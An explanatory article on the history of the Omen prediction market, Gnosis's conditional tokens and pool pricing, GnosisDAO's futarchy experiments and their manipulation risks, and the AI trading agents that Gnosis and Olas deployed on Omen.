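# Omen, Gnosis and Seer: prediction markets, futarchy and AI forecasting agents

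## How Omen grew out of Gnosis's early prediction markets

Omen is a prediction market that opened in 2020. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single company controls it. Gnosis, a company that set out in 2015 to build its own prediction markets, wrote Omen's smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. AI agents later began trading on Omen, and a newer market, Seer, reuses the same contracts.

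In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a claim pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the candidate a 60% chance expects to profit by buying below 60 cents or selling above it, so the price drifts towards what the traders jointly believe, and onlookers can read it as a probability. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) distinguish these markets from bookmaking in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets. All buyers of a claim in a prediction market hold identical contracts, so they can sell them before the event, whereas a bookmaker's customer holds a personal contract at the odds offered when they bet.

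People usually put prediction markets on a blockchain so that anyone can open one without permission, even on a topic too odd for a betting company. A contract holds the stakes, so winners do not depend on an operator's honesty. The same openness let "assassination markets" appear on Augur, an early rival of Gnosis, in 2018. The Foresight Institute's *Prediction & Replication Markets, Augur, Metaculus, Gnosis, Oracle Problems, Beauty Contests* summarizes a seminar at which the economist Robin Hanson saw no advantage in decentralization, arguing that electronics already give global access and that decentralization just gets around financial laws. In defence of decentralization, Gnosis co-founder Martin Köppelmann mentioned being able to start a market on the spot that anyone in the world could bet in, but did not know how useful that was.

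### Gnosis from 2015 to 2020

According to GnosisDAO, Köppelmann and Stefan George founded Gnosis in 2015. The Hasso Plattner Institute, where both studied, gives the date as 2017, the year the company became widely known. On 24 April 2017 Gnosis sold its own token, GNO, in an auction with a falling price. Bidding opened at about $30 a token and was to end once buyers had paid in $12.5 million or taken 9 million of the 10 million tokens. CoinDesk's *ICO Insanity?* explains that buyers who waited would pay less and Gnosis would keep a smaller share of the tokens. At $3 a token, $12.5 million would have bought about 4.2 million GNO.

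Buyers did not wait for the price to fall. Gnosis's token sale closed in 12 minutes at $30 a token, as Chavez-Dreyfuss reported for Reuters. The company sold about 5% of the tokens and kept the other 95%, at a paper valuation above $300 million.

After that Gnosis had money but lacked users, and its founders have given different reasons. Köppelmann told the Foresight seminar that people were not very interested. Gnosis put $5,000 into markets to attract serious forecasters, then $50,000 into each, but neither was enough. Köppelmann argued that these markets are zero-sum, so experts earn only if other people keep losing, and few such people take part outside sport and perhaps US presidential elections. Hanson replied that Gnosis probably had a marketing problem, since a new kind of work takes time to catch on. Ingamar Ramirez of DXdao told DeFi Prime that George blamed liquidity, because transaction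 fees were absurdly high and keeping prices on offer in every market took too much time and money. In The Defiant's *The History of Crypto Prediction Markets*, a third co-founder, Friederike Ernst, pointed to clumsy software and unclear regulation.

Software could address the problem George identified, and his explanation shaped Omen. The problem Köppelmann identified is harder to fix with software, as the arithmetic of Omen's pools shows later.

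Meanwhile, Gnosis found that it was spending its effort on things that prediction markets needed but Ethereum, the blockchain it used, lacked. Its shared wallet, Gnosis Safe, began as one of these. Gnosis tested a prediction site called Sight in closed beta in 2019. By July 2020, according to The Defiant, Gnosis had stopped running its consumer site and was concentrating on the underlying technology.

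### Who built Omen

The Defiant credits Omen to DXdao, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), meaning a body whose token holders vote on its funds and rules. Kleros' *A Good Omen*, the announcement of a partner in the project, calls Omen "Gnosis built", and the news site ForkLog has Gnosis launching it in July 2020. The two versions fit together once the work is divided up:

- Gnosis wrote the contracts. Venky, Leonardo and Diogo (2024), in *GIP-113*, a later request for money to build a new Omen interface, say so plainly.
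- Protofire, a development shop, built the first version of the application under a GECO grant, GECO being Gnosis's grant programme. Ramirez, speaking from DXdao's side, confirms this, and Protofire's account still holds the code.
- DXdao took that version over, developed and promoted it, and put its own money into the markets.

Gnosis therefore has the better claim to Omen's underlying technology, and DXdao to the live product. Gnosis and the firm DAOstack also supplied the technical basis for DXdao's month-long sign-up, which ended on 28 June 2019. But Gnosis took no part in the first distribution of voting rights, and DutchX's documentation states that DXdao "is not a Gnosis DAO".

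Gnosis also promised DXdao a grant of 10,000 GNO, then worth about $200,000, if interfaces controlled by DXdao brought in at least $20 million of trading volume on Gnosis Protocol, a token exchange that has since become CoW Protocol. Bets on Omen did not count toward the target. Kleros, a blockchain court, was to make the final decision on whether DXdao had met it. It is unclear whether Gnosis ever paid the grant.

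### One coin in, two tokens out

Ernst dates the core of the machinery, the Conditional Token Framework (CTF), to 2017 and 2018. It works as follows for a yes-or-no question.

1. Someone sends one unit of collateral, say 1 DAI (a token that tracks the dollar), to the contract. The contract locks it and issues one YES token and one NO token.
2. The two tokens trade separately. The holder can keep one and sell the other.
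3. Anyone who holds one of each can merge them back into 1 DAI.
4. After the event, a reporter named in advance enters the result. Each winning token redeems for 1 DAI and the losing token is worthless.

Traders can profit by merging or splitting tokens whenever the YES and NO prices don't add up to 1 DAI, which keeps the sum close to 1 and lets people treat the prices as probabilities. Exploring Ethereum's *Gnosis's Conditional Tokens* gives an example: if each token costs 0.40 DAI, a trader can buy 100 of each for 80 DAI and merge them into 100 DAI. If the two prices add up to more than 1 DAI, a trader can split DAI into tokens and sell them at a profit.

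The contract can also always pay what it owes. With Q<sub>Y</sub> YES tokens and Q<sub>N</sub> NO tokens outstanding, the most it can owe is the larger of the two numbers. Splitting adds one to each and merging removes one from each, so before the result both numbers equal the collateral in the contract. Rahman and colleagues include this solvency condition in their definition of a prediction market. They argue that an operator with nothing at stake has no reason to fight a payout, as bookmakers sometimes do.

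Questions with numerical answers differ only in how they pay out. The slides *Omen Architecture* give the example of a market with a range of 1% to 10% and a result of 8.5%. A token on the high side pays (8.5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 83.33% of a unit, and a token on the low side pays the rest. Users can also split an outcome token on a second question, which gives a claim of the form "A, if B happens". GnosisDAO's later plans for futarchy (choosing policies by market forecasts) depend on these conditional claims.

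Gnosis's design leaves each application to decide how the tokens trade and who reports the result.

### Prices from a pool

Omen uses an automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of YES and NO tokens and sets prices by formula, so a trader needs no counterparty. According to Gnosis's *Automated Market Makers for Prediction Markets*, the number of YES tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of NO tokens stays constant between trades. Uniswap, a large token exchange, prices its trades the same way. Rahman and colleagues trace this family of market makers back to Gnosis's research on pricing prediction markets.

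Suppose someone funds a pool with 10 xDAI, the dollar-tracking coin of Gnosis Chain, a low-fee blockchain formerly called xDai. The contract splits the money into 10 YES tokens and 10 NO tokens, and the product of the two amounts is 100. The price of YES is the number of NO tokens divided by the total, 10/20, or 0.50. A trader then spends 5 xDAI on YES, with no fee.

The contract splits the 5 xDAI into 5 YES and 5 NO and adds them to the pool, which then holds 15 of each. To bring the product back to 100, the YES balance has to fall to 100/15, or 6.67. The trader receives the difference, 8.33 YES. The new YES price is 15/(15 + 6.67), or about 0.69. The trader paid an average of 0.60 xDAI per token, which is between the old price and the new one.

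If YES wins, the trader's tokens redeem for 8.33 xDAI, a profit of 3.33. The pool's 6.67 YES tokens are then worth 6.67 xDAI, so its funder has lost 3.33. If NO wins, the pool is worth 15 xDAI and the funder has gained the trader's 5. A bet moves the price less in a deeper pool. With 1,000 xDAI in the pool, the same bet would buy 9.98 tokens and move the price only to about 0.502, but someone has to provide that money. The formula solves George's problem of the missing counterparty by making the pool the counterparty. The pool's funder then becomes Köppelmann's habitual loser, unless fees and mistaken bets make up for the losses to traders who know more.

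DXdao tried this with its own funds. DXdao's *Omen Squad Activity* (2021) covers five markets over about two months. Three of the markets made a profit. In two markets on the launch of Ethereum 2.0, the answer became known quite suddenly, which is the worst case for a pool because traders can take out the winning tokens before the funder withdraws. The most successful market was on the price of ether at year's end. It charged a 4% fee, its price stayed between 30% and 65% as the end approached, and people traded about seven times the money in the pool. Five markets are too few to prove much, but the results fit the pattern expected from the arithmetic.

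In April 2021 GnosisDAO, the body to which Gnosis was handing over its affairs, voted to pay funders directly. *GIP-9*, proposed by jrag.eth, set aside 120,000 GNO over a year, mainly for pools on Omen, and passed with 82% of the vote. The sum was twelve times the grant Gnosis had promised DXdao. jrag.eth argued that other uses of the same capital paid better, so without a subsidy the pools would stay shallow and traders would stay away.

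### Settling a question

A smart contract cannot observe who won an election, so Omen takes its results from Reality.eth, a service where people post answers backed by a bond. Anyone who disagrees can post a different answer with at least double the bond, which restarts the time limit for challenges. If no one challenges the latest answer before time runs out, it becomes final, and people who backed a wrong answer lose their bonds. The rising cost is meant to deter false answers. A participant can also pay to halt this process and send the question to an arbitrator, which for Omen's markets could be Kleros.

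Kleros draws its jurors at random from people who have staked its token, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake to them. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that this pays jurors to guess how the others will vote, when a court's decisions should be independently justified. Rahman and colleagues agree about the incentives but say the method often works anyway, because the truth is the obvious answer for strangers to converge on. On that view, cases are hard when the wording or the evidence allows two obvious answers.

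Two Omen markets were disputed in its first year. The first asked whether the United States would report at least 1,000 COVID deaths on any day in early July 2020. The published counts differed, and the question went to a court whose jurors ruled "Yes". According to an anonymous brief by case302 (2020), the person who had posted a 42 ETH bond for "No" also opened a market on the court's verdict, which could give jurors a financial interest in their own ruling.

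The question for the second market, open since 12 June, was "Will Joe Biden win the 2020 United States presidential election?" On election day, Beck reported in *Who Will Win the US Election* that its pool held 449,073 DAI and YES was priced at 0.64. At that price, a winning 100 DAI bet on YES would have made a profit of about 53 DAI after a 2% fee. Nate Silver's polling model gave Biden a 90% chance. In an essay reposted by HackerNoon, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin later called the comparison between the model and the prediction markets ambiguous, because the model gave Biden better odds but the markets' odds implied an electoral vote count closer to his actual 306.

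Beck found that someone had already asked in the market's comments what would happen if the result was still unknown by 20 December. In December, someone challenged the market's answer. According to Kleros, one side argued that the final result could not be known when the market was due to resolve, because Congress would not count the electoral votes until 6 January. The jurors ruled "Yes" in case 532, and Kleros says the ruling released more than $2.5 million in payouts. Kleros lists the same figure for the COVID case, so one of the two may be a copying error.

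An "invalid" ruling would have hurt the winners. A commenter on *GIP-113* explained in 2024 that Omen's contracts pay every outcome equally in that case, so a YES token bought at 0.64 would have returned 0.50. Reality.eth has since added an "answered too soon" response, which allows a question to be reopened. This response fits the objectors' complaint well, but the same commenter noted that Omen's contracts still could not use it.

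### What outlasted DXdao

Around the end of 2022, DXdao tied the value of its token, DXD, to its treasury and began buying tokens back. It had bought about 9,500 by the time caneyfork.eth wrote *Adjust SWPR & ENS Treasury NAV Liquidity Weight Ratio* the following year. DXdao then closed and gave part of its money to the teams behind its products. A critic in the *GIP-113* thread said the grants for two of those products exceeded $5 million and had produced no visible results. Venky, who worked on both, replied that a vote had divided the money among three teams, and listed what they had launched. Omen's original website went down. By 2024, GnosisDAO owned Omen, one delegate was calling it an idle asset, and the AI developers at Gnosis had moved their agents' trading to a new interface, Presagio.

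Gnosis's contracts were much more successful on Polymarket, which also started in 2020. Polymarket became the best-known blockchain prediction market during the 2024 US election, and the owner of the New York Stock Exchange has since moved to invest up to $2 billion in it. Rahman and colleagues describe Polymarket's core code as Gnosis's Conditional Token Framework. Users still deposit a dollar to get one YES token and one NO token, and can redeem the winning token for a dollar.

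Polymarket kept less of the rest of Omen's design. Its early market-maker code borrowed from Omen; TokenUnion's *Polymarket AMM Maths* includes functions from the Omen repository. Polymarket later added an order book, in which traders post their own prices and a server matches them off the blockchain, so it no longer needs a pool funder behind every bet. It sends disputes to a token vote run by another project, UMA, whereas Omen used Reality.eth and Kleros.

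Other teams adopted the framework, the layer in which Gnosis had made the fewest design decisions. It was easy to reuse because they didn't have to accept Omen's view of how people should trade or who should judge outcomes. For the same reason, the framework explains little of Polymarket's success, which The Defiant attributes to low minimum bets, cheap transactions and a clean interface. Ernst warned against drawing conclusions from the winner alone, since many teams built prediction markets on the same contracts and "didn't make it".

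## Gnosis's experiments with futarchy

Futarchy is a form of government that Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. People vote on a measure of success, and the government adopts the policies that traders in betting markets expect to raise it. Brave New Coin's *Markets for the Future* lists three assumptions behind Hanson's case: democracies fail largely because they don't pool the information people already have; it is fairly easy to tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones; and betting markets are the best way known to pool information.

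Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, gave an example in which voters choose GDP ten years ahead as their measure and someone proposes bailing out the banks. Traders buy and sell two tokens that each pay $1 per trillion dollars of GDP, one only if the bailout happens and the other only if it doesn't. Over two weeks the bailout token averages $24.94 and the other $26.20, so traders expect GDP to be $1.26 trillion higher without the bailout, and the government rejects it. The market then reverses every trade in the bailout token. Ten years later the other token pays out according to actual GDP.

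Buterin thought futarchy would suit a DAO better than a country because a DAO can maximize the price of its own token, while citizens disagree about what to maximize. In his design, the market determines only who receives a batch of newly issued tokens, so the worst result is a wasted batch. The DAO also hands out the tradable claims for free, so people take part by default. This was meant to answer the complaint, which Köppelmann later repeated, that zero-sum markets give most people no reason to join.

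The same essay describes another problem, which applies to nearly everything Gnosis later tried: traders have trouble profiting from what they know about a decision when its effect is small. Suppose an analyst expects a company's shares to be worth $7.20 in a year if its chief executive stays, give or take $2.50, and thinks the executive adds only $0.08 of that. The markets price the shares at $7.70 if the executive stays and $7.40 if not, an implied contribution of $0.30. The analyst thinks this is far too high but has no good way to profit. Only one of the two markets will count, probably the one in which the executive stays, so the analyst ends up betting against the whole company, and ordinary swings in its share price are much larger than a difference of a few cents. Buterin concluded that futarchy would probably work well for large decisions and much less well for small ones.

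### Early tests and a demonstration

Gnosis first planned to test whether someone with a motive could push a market to a false price. The Ethereum Foundation paid for at least three experiments over two months. According to Brave New Coin, one market would resolve to the output of a contract that was certain to return 5. Another would resolve to either 0 or 10, depending on a random seed. In both, Gnosis would reward manipulators who moved the price away from its expected value. A third market, on Ethereum's mining difficulty at a future date, would simulate futarchy more directly.

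The two manipulation tests differ in the risk a trader takes by correcting a false price. If a manipulator pushes the price to 7 in the market that always resolves to 5, anyone can sell for a guaranteed profit of 2. If 0 and 10 are equally likely in the random market, selling at 7 also earns 2 on average, but the seller loses 3 half the time. Governance markets carry that kind of risk, so results from the random market would have been especially useful. It is unclear whether Gnosis published any.

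In 2019 Gnosis turned to the contracts that futarchy would need. In *Conditional Tokens*, a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon 5, Ernst and George presented the framework as a way to show how a possible event affects an asset's value. The same year, three Gnosis developers, Alan Lu, Andre Meyer and Anton Shtylman, built a demonstration. *Conditional Markets for GIP Proposals*, a later post on Gnosis's forum, describes its three questions about DAI: whether the "stability fee" (the interest that borrowers pay) would exceed 17.5%, whether the supply would exceed 81 million, and whether DAI would trade above one dollar. A user could bet that if the fee was above 17.5% and the price above a dollar, then the supply would be below 81 million. The poster recalled checking the documentation to work out how the fee affected supply. The demonstration showed that the contracts could express linked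 claims, but it left no record of how accurate its forecasts were.

### GnosisDAO's first markets

GnosisDAO launched in November 2020 with 1,000 ETH and 20,000 GNO to fund markets on its own proposals. Votes were still weighted by GNO holdings, and voters could ignore the markets. "We are not going all in on futarchy on day 1," Köppelmann said in CoinDesk's *New GnosisDao Bets on 'Futarchy,' a Prediction-Market Governance Model* (2020). The launch announcement, published as Coinspeaker's *The DAO of Value* (2020), called the arrangement "minimum viable futarchy".

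GnosisDAO's *README* required two Omen markets for every proposal that reached the final vote. In both, people bet on whether the proposal would pass, using GNO in one and a dollar-tracking coin in the other. An app called Gnosis Impact compared the two markets to calculate how traders expected the proposal to affect the price of GNO.

*Math example for conditional investing*, another forum post, illustrates this with GNO trading at 60 DAI. In the DAI market, a YES token costs 0.60 DAI, so traders give the proposal a 60% chance of passing. In the GNO market, a YES token costs 0.63 GNO, worth 37.80 DAI. The buyer gets one GNO only if the proposal passes, so dividing 37.80 by 0.60 gives a GNO price of 63 DAI if it passes. The same calculation for NO tokens, 0.37 × 60 / 0.40, gives 55.50 DAI if it fails. Traders therefore expect GNO to be worth about 13.5% more if the proposal passes than if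 it fails.

By February 2021 only two proposals had gone through this process, and GnosisDAO's *GIP-5* asked to drop it. Its main complaint was that whoever funded the markets lost the money. A DAO's vote count is public during voting, so once the result was clear, traders bought up the winning tokens. DXdao had found the same weakness in Omen's pools. By the pool formula, ignoring fees, someone who puts 1,000 DAI into a pool at even odds has only about 100 DAI left by the time the winning side costs 0.99. *GIP-5* argued that this cost made it pointless to vote on anything worth less than $100,000. It also called the forecasts inaccurate, because they worked only while the result was in doubt and fees reduced the profit from correcting them.

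Removal won 98.6% of the vote, with 61,190 GNO. It is unclear whether that was enough for a quorum, which the launch rules set at 10% of circulating GNO, or about 138,400. But the process Gnosis now publishes has no market step.

*Conditional Markets for GIP Proposals*, from the same early months, suggested forecasting outcomes more directly tied to each proposal than the token price. One market would forecast how many people voted in the month after a proposal passed, and another whether a new Gnosis exchange would reach a third of Uniswap's trading volume within three months. This would have eased the problem of small effects, since a change in voting rules should affect turnout much more than the price of GNO, but a proposal could raise turnout and still be a bad idea. The post also suggested paying successful forecasters extra GNO, but acknowledged that a trader could collect it without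 risk by betting on both sides. GnosisDAO does not appear to have run these markets.

### The 2026 pilot

Futarchy returned to GnosisDAO through Futarchy Labs, whose chief executive is Kelvin Santos, who writes as kas.eth, and whose chief scientist is Hanson. In *From Predicting Events to Creating Value*, Santos used the lending project MakerDAO to explain why a DAO might want futarchy markets. MakerDAO announced in August 2024 that it would rename itself Sky, and ten days later its token was down 20%, though nobody could be sure that the new name was the cause. When token holders voted on the name, four entities cast almost all the votes in favour. A pair of conditional markets could have estimated the name's effect beforehand and given smaller investors a way to oppose it.

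kas.eth, in *GIP-145*, asked GnosisDAO for a nine-month pilot. Voting ran from 7 to 14 February 2026, and 117,290 GNO, or 99.8%, went in favour. About 6 GNO went against and 265 abstained. The DAO would lend $100,000 in GNO and ether, which Futarchy Labs could use only to fund trading pools and had to return within nine months. Futarchy Labs charged no fee. The estimates were purely advisory, and GnosisDAO could end the pilot at any time.

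A single trade shows how these markets work. Prices are in sDAI, an interest-earning version of DAI.

1. A trader splits 1,000 sDAI into 1,000 YES_sDAI and 1,000 NO_sDAI.
2. The trader spends the YES_sDAI on YES_GNO at a price of 103 and gets 9.71 YES_GNO. The NO_sDAI stays untouched.
3. If the proposal passes, the YES_GNO becomes 9.71 ordinary GNO and the NO_sDAI is worthless.
4. If the proposal fails, the YES_GNO is worthless and the NO_sDAI becomes 1,000 sDAI, so the trader is back at the start.

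The trader has agreed to buy GNO at 103, but only if the proposal passes. If it passes, the trader's holding is worth about 1,049 sDAI if GNO then trades at 108, and about 951 if it trades at 98. Someone who expects the proposal to do harm can split GNO in the same way and sell the YES_GNO. If NO_GNO trades at 100 while YES_GNO trades at 103, the market's estimate is that passing the proposal would raise the price of GNO by 3%.

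This arrangement fixes the flaw that made the 2020 markets fail. Omen's pools held YES tokens against NO tokens, so one side always ended up worthless. In the pilot, one pool holds YES_GNO and YES_sDAI and the other holds NO_GNO and NO_sDAI. Whichever way the vote goes, everything in one pool turns back into ordinary GNO and sDAI. According to kas.eth, the funder bears only the losses of an ordinary GNO trading pool. The proposal's odds of passing also don't affect the price, because they change the values of YES_GNO and YES_sDAI equally.

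A small panel beside each proposal on Snapshot, the site where GnosisDAO votes, would show voters the current YES and NO prices and the percentage difference between them. If the pools held enough money, Futarchy Labs could also calculate five-day average prices and make a recommendation when the difference exceeded 1% in either direction.

kas.eth set three tests of success:

- The prices should carry information. Futarchy Labs would compare the five-day averages for YES_GNO, NO_GNO and ordinary GNO with the average price of GNO in the 24 hours after the outcome.
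- DAO members should find the estimates useful, or at least thought-provoking, and want to continue.
- Markets should attract real activity, for example more than 10 users and $20,000 of trading each.

The price comparison is a weak test. If a proposal passes, nobody finds out what GNO's price would have been if it had failed, so nobody can check the 3% directly. The price can also easily move by more than 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over many proposals would help, but GnosisDAO does not vote on many.

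The nine months ended in mid-November 2026. As of early December, Futarchy Labs does not appear to have published its promised final report or results for individual proposals. In its *GIP FAQ*, Gnosis expects successful proposers to post updates after 30, 60 and 90 days and a completion report at the end.

GnosisDAO's voting record suggests that few proposals were uncertain enough for the markets to produce useful estimates. DefiLlama, a data site, lists six numbered proposals on which voting opened and closed between the pilot's approval and late August. Five of them got more than 96% of the vote. When a proposal is almost certain to pass, trades in the NO market will almost certainly be reversed, so people have little reason to correct the NO price, even though the estimate depends on it as much as on the YES price. *Votes as buy orders*, a thread on an Ethereum research forum, describes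 the opposite case, in which a proposal has almost no chance and nobody has a reason to tie up money opposing it. Its suggested remedies include charging proposers a fee of 1% of the money they ask for, to discourage hopeless proposals. The exception among GnosisDAO's six votes was GIP-150 in May, which drew about 602,000 GNO, 72% of it against, so the results from that market would be the most interesting to see.

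The pilot was also small. In *PIP-72*, the token-trading service Velora set up a similar advisory trial with $50,000, run by the same team. By contrast, MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, lets markets decide proposals outright. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* calls it the first practical application of futarchy. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, a total that is not limited to MetaDAO.

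### What a conditional price measures

Even with plenty of money and honest traders, the gap between the YES and NO prices may not equal the effect of the decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of Tesla's board chair using two markets on the share price to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Suppose the board would fire Musk only after learning of some disaster at the company. Traders would then expect a low share price if he is fired, even if firing him would help, because the firing would reveal bad news.

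A proposer can exploit this gap. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on the same Ethereum research forum, assumes a DAO that passes any proposal whose YES price is at least 2% above its NO price. Someone asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a big exchange joins in, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise. On average the campaign loses $280,000. But if the exchange will answer while the market is open, traders know that the proposal will mostly pass in the cases where the exchange says yes. They price YES tokens for those cases, in which the campaign gains $600,000, and this can push the YES price past the 2% threshold before the exchange answers. The post acknowledges that the example overstates the effect, since the proposal would also pass in some bad cases, which would lower the price.

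The proposed remedy is to make some decisions at random. In most cases, chosen at random, the DAO follows the market's recommendation and cancels all the bets. In the rest, it decides at random and pays out the bets. The price then can't reflect whatever information made the proposal pass, because bets pay out only when the decision was random. This should work in principle, but token holders would be hard to persuade, because the DAO would sometimes have to carry out proposals that everyone thought were bad. GnosisDAO's pilot didn't randomize any decisions, so its prices would have reflected whatever a yes vote by GNO holders revealed.

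Thin markets are also cheap to move. If the whole $100,000 had backed one GnosisDAO proposal, each pool would have held about $50,000 of GNO and $50,000 of currency, since splitting lets the same money fund both pools. By the formula for an ordinary pool, about $250 of buying would raise the YES price by 1%. Futarchy Labs had permission to concentrate the funds up to five times, which would raise the amount needed to about $1,250. The buyer would keep most of that money's value, either as GNO bought at a slightly inflated price or as a refund if the proposal failed.

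Buterin reports the standard reply to concerns about manipulation from Hanson and the economist David Friedman. They argue that other traders can profit by correcting a false price and that averaging over several days gives them time to do so, so a manipulator has to outspend all of them. Paul Hewitt, a critic of futarchy, doubted that traders would recognize a false price, since they might assume it reflected information that other people had. Correcting the price also depends on traders paying attention, and a pilot with a target of a little over ten users per market might not have had many who did.

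*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that even attentive traders may not trade against a bad proposal. Suppose a proposer wants $1 million for useless consulting. The YES token should be worth $0.98, but the proposer has to keep its price at $1.02 for the proposal to pass, and so loses $0.04 on every token that opponents sell. Opponents would have to sell 25 million tokens to make the scheme unprofitable. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens and collects $1 million. Many holders won't sell because they would have to leave the project if the proposal passed, and they would rather accept a small loss.

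Short selling would help, since people who own no tokens could then bet against the proposal. But they risk betting against someone who knows more than they do. In another of the post's examples, a proposer keeps the details of a deal secret. A sceptic who thinks the deal is probably bad could bet against it, making $26,000 if it is bad and losing $60,000 if it is good. With a 40% chance that the deal is good, the bet loses $8,400 on average, so the sceptic doesn't make it.

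A commenter with experience of Kleros's governance thought the problem was more theoretical than practical. If Kleros approved a payment that drained 1% or 2% of its value, the commenter would price its token 5–10% lower, because approval would be a sign that more such payments could get through. Holders who reason this way would sell, and the proposal would fail. The post's author replied that many holders value their tokens so far above the market price that they still wouldn't sell. The author also pointed out that the commenter's defence relies on prices reflecting what a decision reveals, which randomizing would remove, so a DAO can't fully have both protections.

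Some schemes work even when the market price is correct. A company that supplies a DAO's trading funds could ask for $500,000 for work worth $100,000, and threaten to withdraw its funds if refused. The threat lowers the NO price, so the market correctly favours paying. According to the post, the only remedy is to have reviewers reject such proposals before trading starts. But those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's proposals, which is the kind of power futarchy was supposed to replace. In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson notes that existing organizations use laws and social norms to limit proposals that merely shift value from some owners to others, with imperfect results. GnosisDAO's pilot left the decision with its voters, so a proposer who fooled the market would still have needed a majority and at least 75,000 GNO in favour.

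## The info finance argument and AI agents on Omen

Gnosis's markets repeatedly had too few traders, and in 2024 Buterin argued in two essays that AI could supply them. In the January essay, on combining blockchains with AI, he mentioned AIOmen, a version of Omen for AI traders. In the November essay, he generalized the idea and called it info finance, but did not mention Omen.

Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes Buterin's November essay at length. Buterin defines info finance as a discipline in which you "start from a fact that you want to know" and then design a market to get that information from participants. Bettors make forecasts that anyone can read. Info finance also includes decision markets like the ones GnosisDAO tried.

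Buterin thought many of the most interesting uses were small questions, perhaps millions of them, about decisions that each matter little. People rarely trade on such questions because a skilled trader won't do a detailed analysis for a few hundred dollars of profit, and most topics attract too few naive traders. Köppelmann also complained about this shortage of naive traders. AI traders cost much less, so Buterin expected "reasonably high-quality info elicited even on markets with $10 of volume". Any subsidy a question still needed would be small.

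### What a 10 xDAI market pays

Omen's pool formula lets us check this. In a market with no fee and 10 xDAI in its pool, YES starts at 0.50. An agent that correctly estimates a 90% chance of YES buys until the price reaches 0.90. It spends 20 xDAI on 26.67 YES tokens with a total expected value of 24 xDAI, so its expected profit is 4 xDAI. If the correct probability is only 60%, the agent spends 2.25 xDAI on 4.08 tokens with a total expected value of 2.45 xDAI, and its expected profit is about 0.20 xDAI.

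Moving the price from 0.50 to a correct probability p in a pool of L xDAI earns L × (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))) on average. When p is close to 0.50, this is about 2L(p − 0.50)², so halving the error cuts the reward to about a quarter. In a pool of 10 xDAI, correcting a price that is 5 percentage points off earns about 0.05 xDAI.

Twenty cents is too little to pay a person to read one news article, but it could pay for a model query that costs a cent or two, even after a 2% fee like the one in Omen's 2020 election market took about 0.05 xDAI of it. So the info finance argument holds on cost, at least where the starting price is badly wrong.

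The larger reward also carries a larger risk. To earn an average of 4.00 xDAI, the agent has to stake 20 xDAI, twice the money in the pool. It gains 6.67 xDAI nine times in ten and otherwise loses its whole stake. An agent that trades in hundreds of markets can recover from those losses, and its developer can spread the cost of building it over all of them.

### Who pays the agents

The agent's profit is the pool funder's loss, so whoever funds the market pays for the forecast, up to the full 10 xDAI in this example. On Omen, much of this money came from Gnosis's side. According to *Omen 2.0* (Venky, 2024), every market created by an AI agent received a budget for its pool, and GnosisDAO would manage the pools.

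No one will keep paying for a market's answers unless someone wants them. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything*, by the creator of Google's current internal prediction market, raises the possibility that only bettors use these markets. It suggests looking for demand from firms, the media and policymakers as a sign that the forecasts are useful. In February 2026, Buterin made a related complaint that prediction markets were drifting towards sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets, which attract money but give the public little information.

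A buyer could also skip the market and ask a model directly. If a query costing a few cents gives an answer of 90%, the buyer in the example pays 4 xDAI through the pool for the same number. The market is worth the extra money if the buyer doesn't know which model to trust, or if several agents with different information can improve on each other's estimates.

Competition between agents reduces what each can earn. The first agent to move the price to 0.60 earns the whole 0.20 xDAI, and a second agent with the same estimate has nothing left to correct. If 20 equally fast agents each spend 0.01 xDAI on a query, their total cost equals the reward, so each breaks even on average.

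Economists call a general version of this problem the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, builds on the paradox and argues that language models reduce some differences in what traders know while creating new systemic risks. One risk for Omen is that agents using the same model will share its mistakes, so a price set by 20 such agents may look like a consensus but reflect only one model's forecast.

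### The agents that Gnosis and Olas built

The first AI traders used aiomen.eth.limo, a copy of the old Omen site, which DXdao had stopped developing in 2022. Gnosis and its AI team, Gnosis AI, ran the copy with Olas, a network founded in 2021 to let people own shares in AI agents.

In *Meet Gnosis AI*, an undated post, Gnosis cites Buterin's January essay and calls rational participants the missing ingredient in prediction markets. The Gnosis AI team wrote several trader agents, each with its own strategy for answering yes-or-no questions. The team hoped accurate agents would make the markets worth reading, which would attract human traders, whose money would attract more agents. It also built a "social agent" that posted on Twitter and Farcaster about the reasoning behind one trader agent's bets. Developers can use Gnosis's agent library on other platforms too, including Polymarket and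 Manifold, a play-money market.

Olas divided the work among four kinds of agent:

- Market creators open questions about current events and fund the pools.
- Traders choose markets and place bets.
- Prediction brokers, also called Mechs, sell probability estimates to the traders.
- Closers settle the results.

In a typical bet, a trader finds an open market and pays a broker on the blockchain for an estimate. The broker sends back a probability, which the trader uses to decide on a bet. After the event, a closer finalizes the result. People can take part by running a trader, which needs money to bet with, or a broker, which needs access to AI models.

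AI agents solve the problem of finding traders. But Buterin's definition of info finance starts with a fact that someone wants to know, and when separate programs pick the question, bet on it and settle it, the market can run without anyone needing the answer.

### Presagio and GIP-113

Venky's team began building Presagio, a new interface for Omen, in March 2024. They wanted people to see how the agents reached their forecasts and how often they were right. In September, Venky and colleagues asked GnosisDAO for $400,000, 600 GNO and control of the omen.eth name.

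Half of the $400,000 was for work that was finished or nearly so. The first $100,000 covered a site where users could find yes-or-no markets, trade and collect their winnings. The second $100,000 covered features such as labels showing which markets and trades came from AI agents. The other $200,000 was for later work, including the features that mattered most for judging the agents, which were a leaderboard of agents and a display of the research and confidence behind each bet.

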